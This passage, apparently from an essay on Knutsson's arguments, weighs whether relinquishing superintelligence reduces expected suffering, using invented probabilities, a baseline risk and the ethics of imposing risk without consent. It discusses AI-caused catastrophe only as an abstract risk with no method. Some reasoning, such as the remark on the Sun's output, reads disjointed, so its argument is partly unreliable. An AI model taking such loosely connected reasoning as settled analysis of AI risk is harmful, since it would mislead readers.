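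Still, one can sometimes decide without precise numbers. In the invented example, relinquishment reduces suffering whenever the chance of the 1,000-unit disaster is above 0.2%. Someone who thinks the chance is between 1% and 20% doesn't need to narrow it down, but someone who thinks it is between 0.01% and 1% should acknowledge that they can't tell from this calculation which option is better.

When a probability is uncertain, the higher guesses also account for most of the average. If the chance of the disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average is about 5%, and *A* is 50.5 units, nearly all of it from the higher guess. Uncertainty about the baseline works the same way, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour relinquishment, and the comparison must include the higher guesses on both sides. If the other source's chance without superintelligence is equally likely to be 5% or 50%,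 the average is 27.5%, and the baseline rises from 5 units to 27.5.

Some of the comparison involves very little guessing. The Sun's output and the tiny share of it that reaches Earth are both well known. Whatever value *A* has, relinquishment can't reduce expected suffering below the baseline.

The formula also doesn't account for Knutsson's argument that it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, purely for someone else's benefit. A driver can justify a slightly higher risk to pedestrians when rushing an injured person to hospital, but not when speeding to give a passenger more pleasure. On this view, building a superintelligence to make happy people happier would be harder to justify than building one to end severe suffering, even if the expected suffering were the same.

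*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests looking for measures that work under many assumptions. Persuading people to care about every being that can suffer is a good candidate. It would tend to reduce the baseline, and it could also reduce *A* if the people who build a superintelligence give it the same concern. Preventing wars is another of Knutsson's examples. He also warns that reducing one risk can increase another. A single world agency that enforced relinquishment, for example, might make tyranny more likely.
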